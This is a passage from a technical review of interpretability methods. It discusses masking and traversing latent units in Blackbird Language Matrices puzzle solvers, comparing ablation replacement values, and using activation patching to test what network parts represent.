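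| Both hold structure, but different features of it | New errors mostly of one kind, such as singular verbs | New errors mostly of another kind, such as wrong attractors | Low, even at equal accuracy |
| The decoder needs both for the same step | Many new errors | Many new errors of the same kinds | High |
| Each part holds a copy that is enough by itself | Few new errors | Few new errors | High, because both stay close to the intact network |

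The first row corresponds to the hypothesis that motivated the mixed layer. The candidates in an agreement puzzle differ only in structure, so if the continuous part holds only word meaning, masking it should hardly increase errors. A large increase would count against a clean separation, even if masking the discrete part increased errors more.

Word meaning seems to affect agreement in practice, even though the grammatical rule doesn't depend on it. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, compared BERT with people on meaningful English sentences and nonsensical ones with the same structure. Both made more agreement errors on the nonsensical sentences, especially with an attractor whose number differed from the subject's, and the effect was stronger in BERT. If the same holds for a puzzle solver, removing word meaning could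 cause agreement errors even when the grammatical information is intact. A few extra agreement errors after masking the continuous part are therefore weak evidence that it stored grammatical number.

The results also depend on the test puzzles, which come in three types. Type I uses the same words throughout a puzzle, type II varies some of them, and type III combines sentences from different puzzles, so the sentences share few words. The companion paper reports F1 scores, which equal accuracy here because the network picks exactly one answer and exactly one is right. Its best solver, trained on type I, was right on 99% of type I test puzzles, 68% of type II and 61% of type III.

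On type I, the solver was right on 99% of 231 test puzzles, so it made only about two errors, too few for kappa to be useful. A better choice is the same solver trained on type II and tested on type III, where it was right on 82% of 3,840 puzzles. That leaves about 700 errors to compare, and the accuracy is not far from the 75% that Klein and colleagues recommend for kappa.

Comparing the three types could also help identify what the continuous part does. If it helps the network recognise the same pattern across different vocabulary, masking it should hurt performance only a little on type I and much more on type III, where the network has to ignore the words. If it stores grammatical number, masking it should noticeably hurt performance on type I too.

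### The errors a network makes before any masking

A masked network's errors have to be compared with those of the intact network, and intact BLM solvers make some types of error much more often than others. Merlo and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on 2,000 puzzles, using sentence embeddings from two language models, Electra and the original OpenAI GPT. In the agreement puzzle, WN1 and WN2 were the most common errors in all four languages they tested (English, French, Italian and Romanian). With GPT's embeddings, which gave worse results overall, the network also made a few agreement errors in many settings. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the grammar but not the logic of the sequence.

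They then tested a solver with two latent levels. The first level compresses each sentence separately into five units, and the second works out the answer from the seven compressed sentences. This solver made far fewer agreement errors than the simple network, and most of its remaining errors were sequence errors.

Suppose that masking some part of such a network adds 200 errors, and 150 of them are WN2. This doesn't necessarily mean that the part stored the number of the second attractor, because the network tends to choose WN2 whenever it fails, and any sort of damage might make it do so on more puzzles. A better test is to compare the mask with random masks that leave about the same accuracy. If they also add mostly WN2 errors, the result is only weak evidence about what the part encodes. New agreement errors would be more informative, because the intact network rarely makes them.

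The uneven baseline also affects misclassification agreement, because it estimates chance agreement only from the puzzles that both networks got wrong. If two masked networks each choose WN2 on 90% of their shared errors, chance agreement is at least 0.81, so they could choose the same wrong answer four times out of five and still have a kappa of about 0.

WN2 is hard to interpret even in the intact network. In the companion paper, almost all errors were of this kind, and Nastase and Merlo read them as local agreement, meaning that the network prefers a sentence in which the verb agrees in number with the nearest noun. People often make a similar mistake. In the 2026 classification, WN2 is a sequence error that *respects* agreement. Both descriptions fit the sentence "the boxes with the labels from the shops are heavy". A third possibility is that the network favours sentences in which the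 verb and all the nouns are plural.

Leaving out sentence 7 instead of sentence 8 could separate these explanations. The correct answer would then have a singular second attractor and a singular verb. If local agreement causes the errors, few should occur on the second attractor, since it already matches the verb. A general failure to follow the sequence should produce about as many as before. Without such a test, a researcher can't tell why a mask adds WN2 errors.

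The alternation puzzles have the same difficulty. The most common error with change-of-state verbs was of the type "the chef melted". Merlo and colleagues describe it as a semantic error when discussing the simple network and as a sequence error when discussing the two-level one. It could be either, because the network may fail to identify which noun is the thing that melts, or it may identify the noun but fail to apply the pattern.

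### Masking the whole layer

Masking the whole latent layer before masking parts of it gives a useful baseline. When every latent unit is set to a fixed value, the decoder produces the same guess for every puzzle, so its answers show what the network does with no information about the context. If it mostly chooses WN2 under this full mask, a rise in WN2 after a partial mask may only be a shift towards this default.

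A more serious reason to run this control is that the agreement puzzles share one template, so the correct answer always has a plural subject, a plural first attractor, a singular second attractor and a plural verb. A decoder could in principle learn one fixed vector that favours sentences with this pattern, and answer correctly without using the seven context sentences. The KL penalty would encourage this. If accuracy stays high with the whole layer masked, masking parts of it can't show how the network solves the puzzle.

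Training one network on puzzles with verbs like "melt" and puzzles with verbs like "eat" would make the shortcut much less useful. The same eight structures would appear as candidates in both, but the correct one would depend on the verb, so a fixed preference for one structure would fail on about half of the puzzles.

### Parts of unequal size

Masking the discrete part of a representation rarely removes the same amount of information as masking the continuous part. A discrete group with two categories can hold one bit, enough to distinguish singular from plural. A continuous unit can hold more, depending on its precision. Masking the part with more capacity will often do more harm, whatever kind of information it holds.

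The agreement sentences show how the size of the discrete part could determine the result. Each sentence has a subject, up to two attractors and a verb that agrees with the subject. There are two options for the subject, and each allows one pattern without attractors, two with one attractor and four with two, which makes 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 14 patterns. A single discrete group with ten categories can't distinguish all of them, so the network would have to put the remaining information in the continuous units or lose it. Four groups with two categories each could distinguish 16. A researcher who masks the continuous part of the network with the single group might find that it holds grammar, because the discrete part was too small to hold all of it.

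Continuous units can also encode categories well. Merlo and colleagues trained an encoder to compress single sentences into five continuous units, and a decoder to pick, from eight candidates, the sentence with the same pattern as the input. On agreement sentences, F1 ranged from 0.90 in Romanian to 0.96 in English, and the latent vectors formed clear clusters by pattern. So a network doesn't need discrete units to encode grammatical information, and one that has both kinds may still use the continuous units for it.

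The best check is to train several networks with different sizes for the discrete and continuous parts and see whether each part still encodes the same kind of information. Within one network, a researcher can mask random sets of continuous units as a control, but can't mask random units within a discrete group, because those units only have meaning together.

### One family of puzzles

BLMs now cover several grammatical phenomena and languages, but the datasets are closely related. The English, Italian and Romanian agreement puzzles started from translations of the French ones. A result that holds in all four languages therefore supports a general claim less strongly than the same result on four independent datasets would.

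The set of candidates also limits which errors a researcher can see. The agreement puzzle cannot show that a network has lost the tense of the verb, or the distinction between "with" and "from", because no candidate differs from the correct answer in those respects. If the loss affects the answer, it will appear under one of the seven existing labels.

In the companion paper's solver, a single latent layer handles both the grammar of each sentence and the pattern across sentences. Nastase and Merlo list this as a limitation and planned to separate the two. The two-level solver of 2026 does so, which makes it better suited to masking. Masking the first level would remove a feature, such as the number of the subject, from each of the seven sentences, while masking the second would affect only what the network infers from the compressed sentences. If agreement errors appeared mostly after first-level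 masks and sequence errors mostly after second-level ones, the network's internal behavior would support the distinction between the two kinds of error, independent of how anyone labelled the candidates.

### The solver and the language model

The latent layer is part of the puzzle solver. BERT produced the embeddings, but the masking doesn't involve BERT's weights, and a unit's function in the solver may not correspond to anything BERT does when it processes a sentence.

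What reaches the latent layer depends heavily on the encoder. Nastase and Merlo trained two solvers of the same kind on 2,073 type II puzzles and tested them on type I. The first received each embedding as a list of 768 numbers and solved 61% of the puzzles. The second received the same numbers in a grid of 48 rows and 16 columns, which let the encoder detect patterns between distant positions, and it solved 86%. A researcher who studied only the first solver's latent layer could easily have underestimated how much information about agreement BERT's embeddings contain.

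Other methods examine the language model's own representations. *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (2024) looks for information about phrases in particular regions of the sentence embedding. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) removes the directions that carry part of speech from BERT's word representations, then tests whether BERT still prefers the right verb. The test uses three sets of 13 sentences, each containing a distracting phrase and written in four versions that combine singular and plural subjects and verbs. If BERT starts to prefer the wrong verb, the removal has changed BERT's own behaviour. By contrast, when a masked puzzle solver chooses a sentence with the wrong verb, BERT's embedding may still contain the right information.

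## Moving single latent units through their range of values

Latent traversal tests a network at many values of a latent unit, whereas setting the unit to zero tests only one arbitrary value. The researcher moves one unit step by step through its range, keeps the other units fixed, and records how the output changes. The method is common in research on images, where the changes are easy to see. A unit that changes only the slant of a handwritten digit probably encodes slant separately from other properties. A unit that changes two properties at once is still entangled by the standard in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024).

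Nastase and Merlo applied traversal to sentences. Their decoder outputs an embedding, which people can't read directly, so they used each output to choose among sentences of known structure.

### A latent layer for sentence patterns

In *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) worked with single sentences instead of whole puzzles. The sentences follow the 14 agreement patterns counted in the previous section, with each attractor inside a prepositional phrase. The test set has 798 sentences, or 57 per pattern.

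The embeddings come from ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect words that another model has replaced in a text. Nastase and Merlo took the 768 numbers that ELECTRA produces for a special token at the start of the sentence and arranged them in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns. The convolutional encoder moves 40 filters, each covering 15 by 15 numbers, across the grid. Another layer compresses the results into five latent units, and the decoder expands them back into a 32 by 24 grid.

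The decoder does not have to reproduce the input. Each item has eight options: a different sentence with the same pattern as the input, and seven sentences with seven other patterns. The network's answer is the option most similar to the decoder's output. Training minimises

L = max(0, 1 − s(c) + (1/7) Σᵢ s(i)) + KL,

where s(c) is the cosine similarity between the output and the correct option, s(i) is the similarity to wrong option *i*, and KL is the usual penalty on the latent layer. Because the loss uses the average of the wrong options, a single close rival costs little. If the correct option scores 0.9, one wrong option 0.95 and the other six −0.3, the first term is zero even though the network gives the wrong answer.

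The network still learned the task almost perfectly. Average F1 over three runs, which here equals accuracy, was 0.9992 in French and 0.997 in English; guessing would give 0.125. With embeddings from BERT and RoBERTa, two related models, it was 0.91 and 0.89. F1 was much lower with two sentence encoders fine-tuned for meaning. It was 0.43 with LaBSE, which was trained on pairs of translations, and 0.67 with a version of MPNet optimised for sentence similarity.

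Nastase and Merlo conclude that this kind of fine-tuning loses structural information. That is plausible, but they did not test the same two models before fine-tuning, and a low score may only mean that this encoder could not find the information. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) reports such a case. Embeddings from DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, never scored above 0.33 on the pattern task, although simple classifiers using them did well on many grammatical tests.

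In the single-sentence experiment from the previous section, Merlo and colleagues repeated this one on ten datasets, averaging ELECTRA's embeddings over all the tokens in a sentence. F1 ranged from 0.896 to 0.975 and was 0.951 on French agreement, well below the 2024 result. Averaging alone can't explain the drop, because in the 2025 study averaged embeddings scored 0.997 on the English sentences and start-token embeddings only 0.955. Details of the implementation or the training run seem to matter about as much as the choice of embedding.

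### Ten values for each unit

The traversal itself has five steps.

1. Encode the training sentences and note the lowest and highest value of each latent unit.
2. Encode a test sentence, which gives five values.
3. Replace the value of one unit with one of ten values between its lowest and highest. Leave the other four alone.
4. Decode the result and find the most similar of the eight options.
5. Do this for every test sentence, and count how often sentences of each pattern led to an answer of each pattern.

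The counts form a confusion matrix with 14 rows for the true patterns and 14 columns for the chosen ones. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Each of the five units has one matrix for each of its ten values, which makes 50 matrices. Since the imposed value does not depend on the sentence, traversal is masking with ten replacement values instead of one.

The customary range of −3 to 3 can be too wide. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes autoencoders in which some units varied much less than the standard normal distribution would suggest. The customary range would have taken those units far beyond the values the decoder received in training, so the researchers used 1.5 times the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images. Nastase and Merlo stayed within the observed range, which is safer.

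The end points of the range come from the least typical training sentences. The other four units keep their natural values, so the combination may be one that no real sentence produces. Some errors at the ends of the range could result from an unfamiliar input.

### What the units appear to encode

On the French sentences, some values of unit 1 made the network confuse patterns that differ only in whether the second prepositional phrase is singular or plural, such as "the box with the label from the shop" and "the box with the label from the shops". Some values of units 2 and 3 made it confuse patterns that have singular subjects and verbs with patterns that have plural ones. Whether the subject is singular or plural therefore depends on at least two units.

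These readings don't explain how the intact network also distinguishes the grammatical number of the first prepositional phrase and how many phrases there are. The published matrices are only a sample, and they don't show whether this information is in units 4 and 5 or in some combination of the first three.

In 2026, Merlo and colleagues gave the same interpretations of the same three units. Training does not favour any particular order of units, so two independently trained networks would rarely encode the same thing in unit 1. It is safer to count the two reports as one result than as a replication.

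The second set of readings comes from English change-of-state verbs, such as "melt". The seven patterns are active sentences ("the chef melted the butter"), passives with and without "by the chef", and the short form "the butter melted", with endings such as "within seconds" or "by chance". Low values of unit 1 made the network mistake agent subjects (the chef) for theme subjects (the butter), and high values had the opposite effect. Merlo and colleagues also found errors that they interpret as a loss of the distinction between active and passive.

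Voice and role almost coincide in these sentences, because an agent is the subject only in active sentences and every passive has a theme as its subject. They can be told apart only in the short form, where "the butter melted" and "the butter was melted" both have a theme as subject. A unit that encoded only role should therefore not affect the choice between these two. If Merlo and colleagues interpret the confusions correctly, unit 1 encodes both voice and role.

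Unit 5 affected the difference between "by the chef" and other prepositional phrases. Low and high values again produced opposite confusions, which Merlo and colleagues take as confirmation that the unit captures one specific kind of information. This is reasonable evidence, since general damage to the decoder would not usually cause opposite errors at opposite ends of the range. But passives with "by the chef" are also one phrase longer than passives without it, so the unit may partly encode length. Active sentences with an object could help test this, because they are as long as the longer passives but have no "by" phrase.

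Some units showed no informative changes, and Merlo and colleagues discuss only two of the five for these verbs. Telling seven patterns apart takes less than three bits, so training may have left some units unused.

### Comparing confusion matrices with kappa

The intact English network makes only two or three errors on the test set (an accuracy of 0.997), which is too few for kappa on correctness to be useful.

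An idealised example shows what the matrix adds. Suppose the intact network makes no errors, a low value of unit 1 always makes the second prepositional phrase singular, and a low value of unit 2 always makes the subject and verb singular. Each plural pattern has a singular twin. The seven wrong options come from 13 other patterns, so the twin is among them on 7/13, or 54%, of the items. Suppose also that the network picks the twin when it is an option and otherwise still answers correctly.

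| | Unit 1 low | Unit 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 798 sentences | 123 | 215 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Kappa on correctness with the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa on answers with the intact network | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Cells off the diagonal that fill up | 4, all for the number of the second phrase | 7, all for the number of subject and verb |

Kappa on answers reflects how many answers changed, but only the matrix shows which distinction the network lost. A cell can be pale even when the network has lost the distinction completely. In this example, each of these cells would contain only about 31 of 57 sentences, because the twin is often not available.

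Kappa looks even worse as a measure when we compare the two ends of one unit's range. If a high value of unit 2 makes every subject and verb plural, it causes errors only on singular sentences, while the low value causes errors only on plural ones. The matrices for the two altered networks are mirror images across the diagonal, as one would expect if both masks had removed the same distinction. But kappa on correctness between the networks is about −0.37, which would normally lead a researcher to conclude that the masks had damaged different abilities.

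The published interpretations are based on visual inspection of heatmaps. They would be easier to check if each matrix came with a count of how often the answer had the correct grammatical number for the subject, each prepositional phrase and so on, and with a control that moves the latent vector the same distance in a random direction.

### What a single zero can miss

For the change-of-state verbs, the matrices varied most at the two ends of a unit's range. Zero is probably nearer the middle, since the KL penalty keeps values spread around it. Zeroing unit 1 might therefore have changed few answers and made the unit look unimportant. Zeroing also could not have shown that one end of the range is associated with agents and the other with themes.

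Some properties appear on only one side of a unit's range. *Controllable Semantic Image Inpainting* (2018) reports this for a network that fills in missing parts of pictures. If a unit has no effect between −3 and 0 but a strong effect above 0, setting it to zero removes the property from the images that had it and leaves the rest unchanged. A researcher who tested only images without the property would see no change.

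Traversal can also reveal that the decoder uses a unit even when another unit would compensate for its loss. In the toy decoder that gave equal weight to two copies of the subject's number, zeroing either unit changed no answer. If the units' values usually lie near +1 and −1 but range from −2 to 2, setting one unit to −2 makes the sum about −1 for plural subjects, so the decoder treats them all as singular. Units 2 and 3 of the French network could work this way. A changed answer would show that the decoder uses the unit, but not that the unit decides the answer at its usual values, because it rarely takes the value −2.

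### Tracing the information back to the embedding

Traversal examines the latent layer. In *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, Nastase and Merlo tried to find where in ELECTRA's embedding the information in that layer comes from.

The researchers changed the encoder so that its filters no longer overlap as they move across the grid. This divides the grid into six regions: two of 15 by 15 numbers, two of 15 by 9, and two narrow ones that together make up the last two rows. Forty filters applied to six regions give 240 outputs, or nodes. Each node feeds only one latent unit in the sparse version, instead of all five as in an ordinary encoder, so the researchers can trace each latent unit back to its own set of nodes.

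Training chooses which unit a node feeds. The weights W from a node to the latent units become

W × softmax(M/τ),

where M is a set of learned scores and τ a temperature. As with Gumbel-softmax, a low temperature pushes one of the factors towards 1 and the others towards 0. Nastase and Merlo call this a mask, but it is part of the design from the start of training, so the experiment tests what a network can learn under this restriction.

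F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.977. The drop is small for such a severe restriction, though it means about 18 errors on the test set instead of two or three. When the researchers built the sparse encoder into a solver for BLM puzzles, performance also didn't drop dramatically, except on agreement puzzles with the most varied training vocabulary.

Nastase and Merlo then compared the values that each node takes for sentences of different patterns. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could come from the same distribution, and removed 83 of the 240 nodes because their values did not differ between patterns. More than 83 nodes may carry no information about the pattern. There are 91 pairs of patterns, and if they tested every pair at the usual 5% level, many such nodes would have differed on some pair by chance.

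For the remaining 157 nodes, they sorted the values for each pattern into 100 bins and measured the cosine distance between the resulting histograms. They did this for pairs of patterns with one minimal difference: the number of one phrase, an extra phrase, or the number of both subject and verb. Only a few combinations of filter and region showed strong differences. Most were in the lower part of the grid, and many in the last two rows, which contain 48 of the 768 numbers. (The distance measures whether two histograms overlap, not how far apart they are, so a tiny but consistent shift can count as much as a large one.)

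### How well this supports localisation

Nastase and Merlo conclude that information about phrases sits in specific regions of the embedding rather than being spread over all of it. Their results do show that a few regions contain a lot of it. The 2025 study adds some support, because the encoder seems to pick up something stable in ELECTRA. A network trained on averaged embeddings scored 0.999 on start-token embeddings, even though the two kinds of vector are almost at right angles.

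The results don't show that the information is absent elsewhere. Different values at a node show that information is present there, as a probe would, but the analysis did not mask any region to see whether performance fell. Any source of enough information can reduce the training loss, so if the encoder got enough from the last two rows, training would have done little to make it use copies in other rows. If F1 stayed high after retraining without those rows, the embedding would hold the information in several places. The regions are also coarse, because Nastase and Merlo kept the filter size from their earlier work and did not search for smaller ones.

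It is also uncertain how much the five latent units reveal about ELECTRA. Training defined the correct answer by its pattern, so the latent layer had to represent patterns if the encoder could extract them. In *Exploring syntactic information in sentence embeddings through multilingual subject-verb agreement*, Nastase, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that the embeddings contain clues, such as phrase boundaries and grammatical number, from which a network can assemble the pattern, but do not contain the pattern as an abstraction. The latent layer also depends on the task. When Nastase and Merlo trained a compressor of this kind as part of a solver for agreement puzzles, the latent vectors separated less clearly by pattern but still clearly by whether the subject and verb were singular or plural, which is what those puzzles are about.

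The sentences are artificial and follow only 14 patterns, none of which has subordinate clauses or unusual word order. A unit that tracks the grammatical number of the second prepositional phrase in these sentences might respond to any noun late in the sentence in natural text.

The readings may also depend on the training run. The 2024 confusion matrices come from one trained network per language. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* reports markedly different encoding patterns in networks trained from different random seeds. In the 2025 study, F1 for BERT's start-token embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.088 over three runs. A stronger test would be to train ten networks, match their units by the confusions they cause instead of by index number, and count how many of the networks have a unit for the second phrase.

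## What to put in place of the masked value

How much a mask harms performance depends on the replacement value as well as the part masked. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an October 2026 experiment on models that reason in a latent layer. One model solved 43% of its test problems with one replacement and 1% with another, although neither replacement contained any information about the problem.

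### Content effects and interface effects

A latent reasoning model works towards its answer in a series of internal vectors, or latent states, instead of writing the steps in words. Wei and colleagues tested two such models on grade-school arithmetic problems: RoT, which produces 32 continuous latent states, and DLR-SFT, which produces a handful of discrete codes from a fixed list. In both models, the part that gives the answer receives the question as well as the latent states, so it could in principle answer without using the latent states.

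Wei and colleagues left the question in place and changed the latent states in four ways:

- Swap: use the latent states from another problem.
- Constant: use one fixed series of latent states for every problem.
- Random: use random vectors of the same length (norm) as the real ones.
- Deletion: remove the latent states altogether.

The effect of each intervention is the drop in accuracy,

Λ = A(intact) − A(changed).

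A swap or a constant keeps realistic latent states in place but breaks their connection to the problem. Random vectors and deletion disrupt the channel itself. Wei and colleagues therefore average the drops in pairs:

Λ(content) = ½ (Λ(swap) + Λ(constant))

Λ(interface) = ½ (Λ(random) + Λ(deletion))

They ran the same tests on CALR, a continuous model they had trained to use its latent states. All accuracies are the percentage of the same 300 problems answered correctly.

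| | RoT (continuous) | DLR-SFT (discrete) | CALR (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 43 | 53 | 64.3 |
| Swap | 42 | 53 | 1.4 |
| Constant | 43 | 53 | 1.1 |
| Random | 1 | 52 | 1.7 |
| Deletion | 1 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Content effect (points) | 0.5 | 0 | 63 |
| Interface effect (points) | 42 | 1.5 | 63 |

RoT needs latent states, but they can come from any problem. DLR-SFT hardly needs them. Only CALR depends on the current problem's own states.

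Replacing RoT's latent states with a constant shows that its answers don't depend on any problem-specific information in them. Deletion alone would have been misleading, because it lowers RoT's score by 42 points and CALR's by 63.5, and a researcher would probably have concluded that both models reason in their latent states.

Deletion would also have given an incomplete picture of DLR-SFT. Wei and colleagues used a separate decoder to turn each model's latent states back into text, then measured what share of the reference solution's arithmetic steps appeared in that text. For DLR-SFT the share was 53%, against 13% when they compared the text with the solution to a different problem. For RoT it was 1% in both comparisons. DLR-SFT's codes therefore contain much of the reasoning, but its answers don't depend on it.

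The experiment doesn't show that models use continuous latent layers and ignore discrete ones. It covers one discrete model, which Wei and colleagues had to reproduce, and the models differ in their training as well as in their latent layers. With 300 problems, a difference of one or two points could also be chance. Answers can also change without affecting accuracy, as when swapping left DLR-SFT at 53% but changed 7% of its answers.

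### Kinds of replacement value

The do-notation for indirect effects also makes it easier to compare replacements. Let *a* be the activation of the part under study, a(x) its natural value on input x, and v the replacement value. The masked model's output on x is

M(x; do(a := v)),

and the common methods differ only in v.

| Method | Replacement value v |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs |
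| Noise | A random draw, or a(x) plus a random draw |
| Resample | a(x′) for another input x′, picked at random |
| Counterfactual | a(x′) for an input x′ chosen to match x |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the outputs closest to those of the intact model |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish total ablation, where v is independent of the current input, from partial ablation, where v depends on that input. Masking in the strict sense is always total. Adding noise to a(x) is partial because some of the original value survives, and counterfactual replacement is partial because the choice of x′ depends on x.

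Li and Janson also distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement values. A replacement can make the network process x as if it were a different input, or create a combination of values that no input would produce. RoT's drop in performance under random vectors is spoofing, since the constant removes just as much information without lowering performance.

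Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to calculate how far a replacement goes. They take pairs of inputs, x and x′, that differ only in one property. If m is the midpoint between a(x) and a(x′), and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then the dose of a replacement v is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ.

The dose is 1 if v is the natural value, −1 if v is the other input's value, and 0 if v is midway between them, where it does not distinguish the two inputs.

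Suppose a unit is 4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones. Replacing its value with zero gives the decoder a singular signal five times the normal strength on every sentence, so the masked model may well become more confident on singular sentences. Replacing it with the mean removes the signal only if singular and plural sentences are equally common, which makes the mean 5, midway between the two values. If a unit is +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and 80% of the reference sentences are plural, the mean is 0.6. Plural sentences then keep 60% of their signal, and singular sentences get a plural signal of the same strength.

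Ahmad and colleagues measured doses in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. With zero, mean or resampled replacements, the dose on these neurons varied between pairs of statements. Even the mean, which was neutral on average, gave large doses to pairs whose natural values were close, because the dose formula divides by the difference between those values.

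### Patching in a value from a chosen input

Masking a part tests whether it matters, but an interchange intervention can test what it represents. Researchers replace the part's value with the value it takes on another, carefully chosen input, then check whether the network gives the answer their hypothesis predicts. "Activation patching" often means the same thing, though some researchers use it for any replacement, including zero.

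*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, gives addition as an example. Suppose a researcher thinks that some part of a language model stores whether to carry a one. If the researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, but gives this part its value from 30 + 47, which has none, the model should answer 32 rather than 42. If the researcher zeroed the part instead, the hypothesis would predict only that the model gets worse at sums with a carry.

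The score is the share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry with a method that learns which directions in the activations to patch. At the best layer, the score was 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B. Either the hypothesis describes these models only partly, or the method did not find the right part.

A single patch can also distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a part stores the *position* of the right answer to a multiple-choice question or its *letter*. Suppose the original question has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the other question uses different letters and the right answer is the second option, Q. When we patch the part's value from the other question into the original, the model should answer B if the part stores the position and Q if it stores the letter.

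Wei and colleagues used this approach to find out what CALR's latent states contribute. CALR generates its 32 states in four blocks, each of which depends on the blocks before it. For each problem, they chose a donor problem with the same final answer but a different first intermediate result, such as 5 × 2 + 10 = 20 for the original 3 × 4 + 8 = 20. They replaced the original's second block with the donor's and had the model regenerate the third and fourth blocks. If the second block carries the intermediate result, the model should calculate 10 + 8 = 18, which is the answer to neither problem.

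The model gave the predicted answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. When Wei and colleagues put the donor's block only into the input of the part that reads out the answer, without regenerating the later blocks, the model gave the predicted answer in 0.8% of cases. With donors that had the same intermediate result but a different final answer, it still gave the original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases. Getting the predicted answer is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would hardly ever produce that number.

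If the replacement value comes from another puzzle, that puzzle must differ from the original in the property under study. The standard agreement puzzles in Blackbird Language Matrices all share one template, so the latent vector of any puzzle should lead to the same grammatical pattern. Swapping a part between two of them might change no answers even if that part encodes all the grammatical information. A network trained on both verbs like "melt" and verbs like "eat" would allow a proper test. If the discrete part stores the type of verb, copying it from an "eat" puzzle into a "melt" puzzle should make the network choose the sentence structure that is correct for "eat".

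The sentence network in the previous section offers another test. Its units 2 and 3 seem to encode whether the subject and verb are singular or plural. If they do, patching both units from a singular sentence into a plural one with the same phrases should make the network choose the singular pattern, provided that pattern is among the eight options.

Li and Janson point out two drawbacks of counterfactual replacement as a measure of importance. Someone has to design suitable pairs for every new task, which may be impossible for some behaviours. And because the donor resembles the original, the patched value can still contain useful information about the original. For example, a matched sentence that differs only in grammatical number has the same length, so patching a unit that encodes length has no effect.

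### Zero in a continuous unit and in a discrete group

The KL penalty makes zero an ordinary value for a continuous unit, but an all-zero discrete group represents no category, and its effect on the decoder is arbitrary. Suppose a decoder adds a constant *b* to the active category's weight and chooses the plural verb if the sum is positive. Raising *b* and lowering every weight by the same amount leaves the choice unchanged for every real category, but it can change the choice for an all-zero group, where the sum is just *b*.

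| | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *b* | 0 | −3 |
| Weight for singular | −1 | 2 |
| Weight for plural | 1 | 4 |
| Sum for a singular code | −1 | −1 |
| Sum for a plural code | 1 | 1 |
| Sum for all zeros | 0 | −3 |
| Sum for ½ and ½ | 0 | 0 |

The two decoders give identical outputs for every code an encoder can produce. Given all zeros, decoder A is exactly on the boundary, while decoder B chooses the singular by three times its usual margin. The training data can't determine which of the two a network becomes, because adding any number to all the weights and subtracting it from *b* leaves every valid sum unchanged. The same holds for the first linear layer of a large decoder, with vectors in place of the numbers. So when a researcher zeroes a discrete group and finds many new singular verbs, these errors may reflect how training happened to divide the total between *b*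 and the weights.

Any replacement that sums to 1, such as ½ and ½, avoids this problem. It may also be closer than all zeros to what the decoder received in training. With Gumbel-softmax, the decoder receives mixtures of categories early in training, while the temperature is high, and these mixtures always sum to 1.

Zero isn't always harmless in the continuous part, either. A continuous unit that stores number as roughly −1 or +1 will rarely be close to 0. Zeroing several units at once can also produce an unusual vector. If five units follow independent standard normal distributions, fewer than 2 in 1,000 vectors lie within a distance of 0.5 of the all-zero point. In an autoencoder without a KL penalty, zero may be far from the data. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) point out in *Circuit Breaking* that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal. They think the mean represents missing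 information better, because it is the most general estimate of a value that the rest of the network can't see.

### Fairer replacements and their costs

The simplest improvement is to replace both parts with their means. For a continuous unit in a variational autoencoder, the mean is usually close to zero anyway. For a discrete group, it is the list of category frequencies, such as 0.7 and 0.3, which sums to 1. The mean is easy to calculate and needs no random draws. But a mixture of categories is still not a category, and a nonlinear decoder may not turn it into an output between those of the individual categories. If the categories aren't equally common, the mean also gives the most weight to the most common one.

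Resampling always gives the decoder a valid category, but some donors will have the same category as the original, and the mask then removes nothing. This happens on half of the items with two equally common categories and on a tenth with ten, so groups with different numbers of categories aren't directly comparable. A researcher can draw donors only from other categories, but then the replacement depends on the current input and always supplies false information. The donor's value may also conflict with the rest of the latent vector. For example, the discrete part may now indicate a plural subject while a continuous unit still indicates a singular one.

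Random donors also add noise to kappa, because each draw produces a different set of errors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of attention heads, makes each random draw once and reuses it in all the conditions it compares. The equivalent for a latent layer is to keep each item's donor the same across all masks, then repeat the whole comparison with several sets of donors.

Another option for a discrete group is to set it to each of its categories in turn, using the same category for every item in a run. Every code is then valid, nothing is random, and the results show what each category does, much as latent traversal does for a continuous unit. However, one group of ten categories needs ten runs, and three such groups masked together need 1,000.

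Another option is the encoder's output for an empty input. When Wei and colleagues trained CALR to produce states that a text decoder could read, they filled the decoder's unused positions with the features of a blank page instead of zeros. For sentence puzzles, the equivalent would be the latent vector of a puzzle with empty sentences. This vector is a real output of the encoder, but the decoder may never have received it in training, and it may not be neutral.

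A researcher could also expose the network to zeros during training by masking units at random, as in dropout, but this changes the network being studied. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that a network with enough capacity can become robust to dropout by copying information into several units. Masking one of these units would then have little effect.

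Measuring content and interface effects separately for each part, as in the CALR experiment, is useful whatever the replacement. If zeroing the discrete part does a lot of damage but resampling it does very little, even on items whose donor has a different category, most of the damage from zeroing comes from the unfamiliar code.

### Whether zero or the mean does more damage

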